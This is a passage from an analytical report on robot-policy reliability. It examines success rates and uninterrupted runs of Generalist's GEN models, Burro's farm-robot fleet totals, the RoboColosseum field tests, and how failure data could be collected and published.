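| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

The rise from 19 to 64 percent is fairly good evidence for the value of pretraining data, because both figures come from versions of GEN-0. It doesn't show whether the volume, variety or quality of the data was responsible. The rise from 64 to 99 percent is weaker evidence about the effect of data. Generalist nearly doubled the dataset, but it also used more computing power, changed its pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model generates actions while the robot is working. It did not test these changes separately.

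The source of the data may also have affected speed. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0. Generalist attributes part of GEN-1's speed to training data recorded with wearable devices, since people work faster with their own hands than through a teleoperated robot that gives them no sense of touch. But GEN-0 also learned from such recordings, so other changes, such as learning from the robot's own experience, must also have contributed. The company acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach a 99 percent success rate and that others would need an even higher rate to be useful.

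### What an unbroken run can prove

Generalist also filmed GEN-1 working for long periods without anyone stepping in. In one run, the robot sorted car parts into kits for over an hour. For the other five runs, the company gave the number of repetitions. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule, which gives the highest failure rate still plausible after n successes in a row.

| Task | Repetitions in a row | Highest plausible failure rate (%) |
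|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5 |
| Packing phones | over 100 | 3 |
| Servicing robot vacuums | over 200 | 1.5 |
| Folding boxes | over 200 | 1.5 |
| Packing blocks | over 1,800 | 0.17 |

These limits hold only if every repetition succeeded. A run without interventions can still include failures, because a badly folded shirt may not require anyone to step in.

The rule also holds only if the company did not pick the run because it went well. A policy that folds boxes correctly 99 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of folding the next 200 without a failure. If the robot keeps going, it will produce a streak of 200 after about 650 boxes on average, or a little over two hours at 12 seconds each. A policy that fails once in 100 attempts could therefore easily produce a film of 200 boxes without a failure. The block run is much stronger evidence, because the same policy would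 need about 7 billion attempts on average to produce a streak of 1,800. The true failure rate on blocks must have been far below 1 percent, at least under the conditions of that run.

Attempts in a single run are also not independent. If all 200 boxes came from one session and the correlation between attempts were 0.1, they would count as only about ten independent trials, and the failure rate across other sessions could be as high as 27 percent. Like the tests of π*0.6, these runs are evidence of reliability under known conditions.

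In a press release about its work with Generalist, the robot-arm maker Elite Robots (2026) listed the block and box runs together with a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. That figure apparently refers to the arm's hardware, so it would not include task failures, such as dropping a mug when the motors are working perfectly.

### Learning from a single demonstration

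Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports how well a robot performs tasks with little new data. The model keeps the last 30 seconds of video and other inputs in memory. A user can insert one recorded demonstration, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, into this memory, and the robot attempts the task without further training. The robot succeeded in 59 percent of attempts, averaged over ten short tasks such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), the average rose to 83 percent.

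A robot that succeeds 83 percent of the time fails about once in six attempts, and the company found that skills learned from one demonstration were more brittle than fine-tuned ones. It published no new endurance runs with these results. GEN-1.5 reduced the data needed for a first working version of a simple skill, but the results don't show how much data is needed to reach a 99 percent success rate.

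The experiments also suggest that fine-tuning can narrow a policy's behaviour. One version learned to put a block in a bowl from five minutes of demonstrations and a single training update. When the researchers covered the bowl with paper, which no demonstration had shown, the robot could remove the paper first. Generalist saw more of this improvisation in models with fewer updates, presumably because they stayed closer to what they had learned in pretraining. Improvisation can help a robot handle situations missing from its task data, but Generalist warned when discussing GEN-1 that a robot may also improvise in ways its user does not want.

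### A fleet of farm robots

Burro sells self-driving carts for farms and other outdoor sites. According to Burro, the carts navigate with laser scanners, cameras and bumpers, and they mainly drive and carry loads. They do not run on VLAs, and their work is usually easier than handling objects. A cart that meets something unfamiliar can often stop and wait for a person, but an arm that stops halfway through loading a mug may drop it.

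Burro's *Built for the Jobs Your Current Automation Can’t Touch* (2026) puts the fleet at over 750 robots, with more than 1 million hours of data and 200,000 miles of autonomous driving. These totals are far larger than Generalist's longest published run, but they are hard to interpret. RoboBusiness' *Vibhor Sood*, a conference profile of Burro's head of engineering, reports that the robots have operated for more than 100 years in total and travelled the equivalent of nine laps of the planet. That is about 224,000 miles in 877,000 hours, or a quarter of a mile an hour. If both totals cover the same period, the robots must have stood still for most of it. To judge reliability from the totals, a reader would need to know how many of those hours the robots spent driving and how often a person had to help.

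The fleet's experience shows that field data can reveal conditions its developers did not expect. Sood (2026), in *Simulation Didn't Teach us This*, names sensor interference and changing conditions in greenhouses as examples that simulation had not predicted. Burro (2026) has since combined its field data with simulated data to develop its newest robot, and tested the software in simulation before taking it outdoors. Developers can then use simulation to vary a problem the fleet has already met, for example by changing the light in a greenhouse.

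### Can robots collect their own data at work?

Many developers hope that robots will eventually collect the data they need while doing paid work. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data* describes the expected cycle, in which the company with the best robots gets the most good data, uses it to improve them, and can then deploy more. Burro's fleet is a partial example, since its robots did useful work for years while recording the conditions they encountered.

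Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to Understanding AI. A robot must be useful before anyone will deploy it, but making it useful takes a lot of data. Companies therefore have to get that data first, without deployed robots. Generalist is trying to do this with wearable devices, which let people record data before any robot is good enough to sell.

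The number of robots also affects how many failures a developer can record. Suppose 100 customers each have one robot that loads 1,000 mugs a day. At 90 percent reliability, the fleet records 10,000 failures a day, but each customer has to deal with 100 of them and will probably send the robot back. At 99.9 percent, each customer deals with one failure a day, and the fleet still records 100. A developer with a single robot would record only one. Deployment can therefore supply many examples of rare failures, but mainly to a developer that already has reliable robots and many customers.

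Even a large fleet collects data only where customers use it. If customers buy robots for tidy kitchens with standard racks, the recordings will come from those kitchens. A developer that wants to sell to other households would still have to send robots or people there to collect data.

Developers disagree about when to put robots to work. McCormick and Beard (2026), in *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind*, describe the predominant view in the industry as a bet that robots will become useful once data and computing power pass some threshold. Beard, who runs the robot maker Standard Bots, is betting on gradual progress instead. A robot with one narrow job needs less coverage in its training data and can start recording new data at work sooner, but that data will be mostly about that job.

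Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, estimates in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025) that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 percent of the time at low cost, and another ten years for each additional nine of reliability. GEN-1 followed GEN-0 by only five months, and the average on the three tasks rose from 64 to 99 percent. This fast improvement doesn't contradict Brooks's estimate, which is for products that work 99.9 percent of the time and whose limitations people understand well.

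### Testing policies in ordinary places

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) tested policies in offices, homes, food courts, factories and other everyday places. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators at 124 sites made 5,699 comparisons. For each comparison, an operator chose a task using the objects available, then ran two systems on it without knowing which they were. The systems were five VLAs and three general AI models, none trained for the specific task.

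No system succeeded in more than 13 percent of attempts in any of six task categories, such as stacking or opening things. The success rate was 30.7 percent on the tasks that operators rated easiest and 0.4 percent on those they rated hardest. In 901 comparisons between a general model and a VLA, the general model got further in 394 and the VLA in 265, while the rest were ties. Training on robot data therefore gave the VLAs no overall advantage in unfamiliar places.

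The same five VLAs did far better in another set of tests, for which the team fine-tuned them on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. π0.5 succeeded in 77.6 percent of attempts on an inexpensive arm, 84 percent on a Franka research arm and 93.6 percent on a two-armed robot. Some of the improvement may be due to easier tasks, since the team chose the tasks in advance, but the results fit the evidence that policies are much more reliable in situations their data covers.

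However, a hundred local demonstrations did not guarantee success. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA 2.0 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but failed every attempt to put a marker in a holder. On a humanoid robot, no policy completed any of the five tasks. Even a policy that succeeds in 25 of 25 attempts could still have a failure rate as high as about 11 percent, so none of these results shows that a policy is reliable enough for a customer.

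### Missing records of failure

Companies have an incentive to publish their best runs, and a list of successes doesn't show which situations the training data missed. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* that the partners in RoboColosseum plan to publish every rollout, including the failed ones. They also plan to offer 10,000 hours of testing, which Nguyen and colleagues pledge to provide free to academic laboratories and partners. RoboArena, an earlier network that tested policies at several universities, released a collection of its data in 2026.

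O'Shei argues that public failures would help developers train robots to recover. A recording that ends in failure shows how the robot failed but not how it could have recovered, so developers would still need to add corrections or use a method such as Recap. To be useful, records also need to include the conditions of each attempt. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* points out that a success or failure alone doesn't show whether the cause was the object's colour, the wording of the instruction or a shifted camera.

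The table compares what different developers and testers have counted.

| Source | Where the robots ran | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist, GEN-1 | Company tests | Success rates, repetitions without intervention |
| Amin and colleagues, π*0.6 | Setting where the robots had practised | Success rates, completions per hour |
| Burro | Customers' sites | Robots, hours of data, miles |
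| Arkhangelskiy | Test of moving objects between bins | Completion, time per object, safety stops |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Offices, homes, factories and other sites | Success, partial progress, tests stopped for safety |

Burro's totals come from paid work but don't measure how often the robots fail. The figures from Arkhangelskiy and from Nguyen and colleagues include safety stops, but they come from tests. RoboColosseum's policies usually fail at open tasks, so their failures are mostly common ones. These failures will reveal large gaps in coverage sooner than they reveal the rare events that stop a policy with a 99.9 percent success rate.

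None of these figures links a choice about training data to failures in service. Generalist's comparison of eight datasets measured prediction error rather than failures, and Nguyen and colleagues gave every policy the same demonstrations. The experiments by Agia, Hejna and their colleagues linked data curation to failures, but only in simulation and the laboratory.

A developer with a fleet could run the missing experiment by training two versions of a policy that differ only in the recordings they learn from, assigning them at random to robots at customers' sites, and counting how often people have to step in. If one version failed in 1 percent of cycles and the other in 0.5 percent, the test would need about 4,700 independent cycles per version to detect the difference. One robot per version, running 1,000 cycles a day, could complete these in five days. But each robot's failures would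 tend to share a cause, such as a badly lit rack, so the cycles would not be fully independent and the developer would need to spread the test over many sites.
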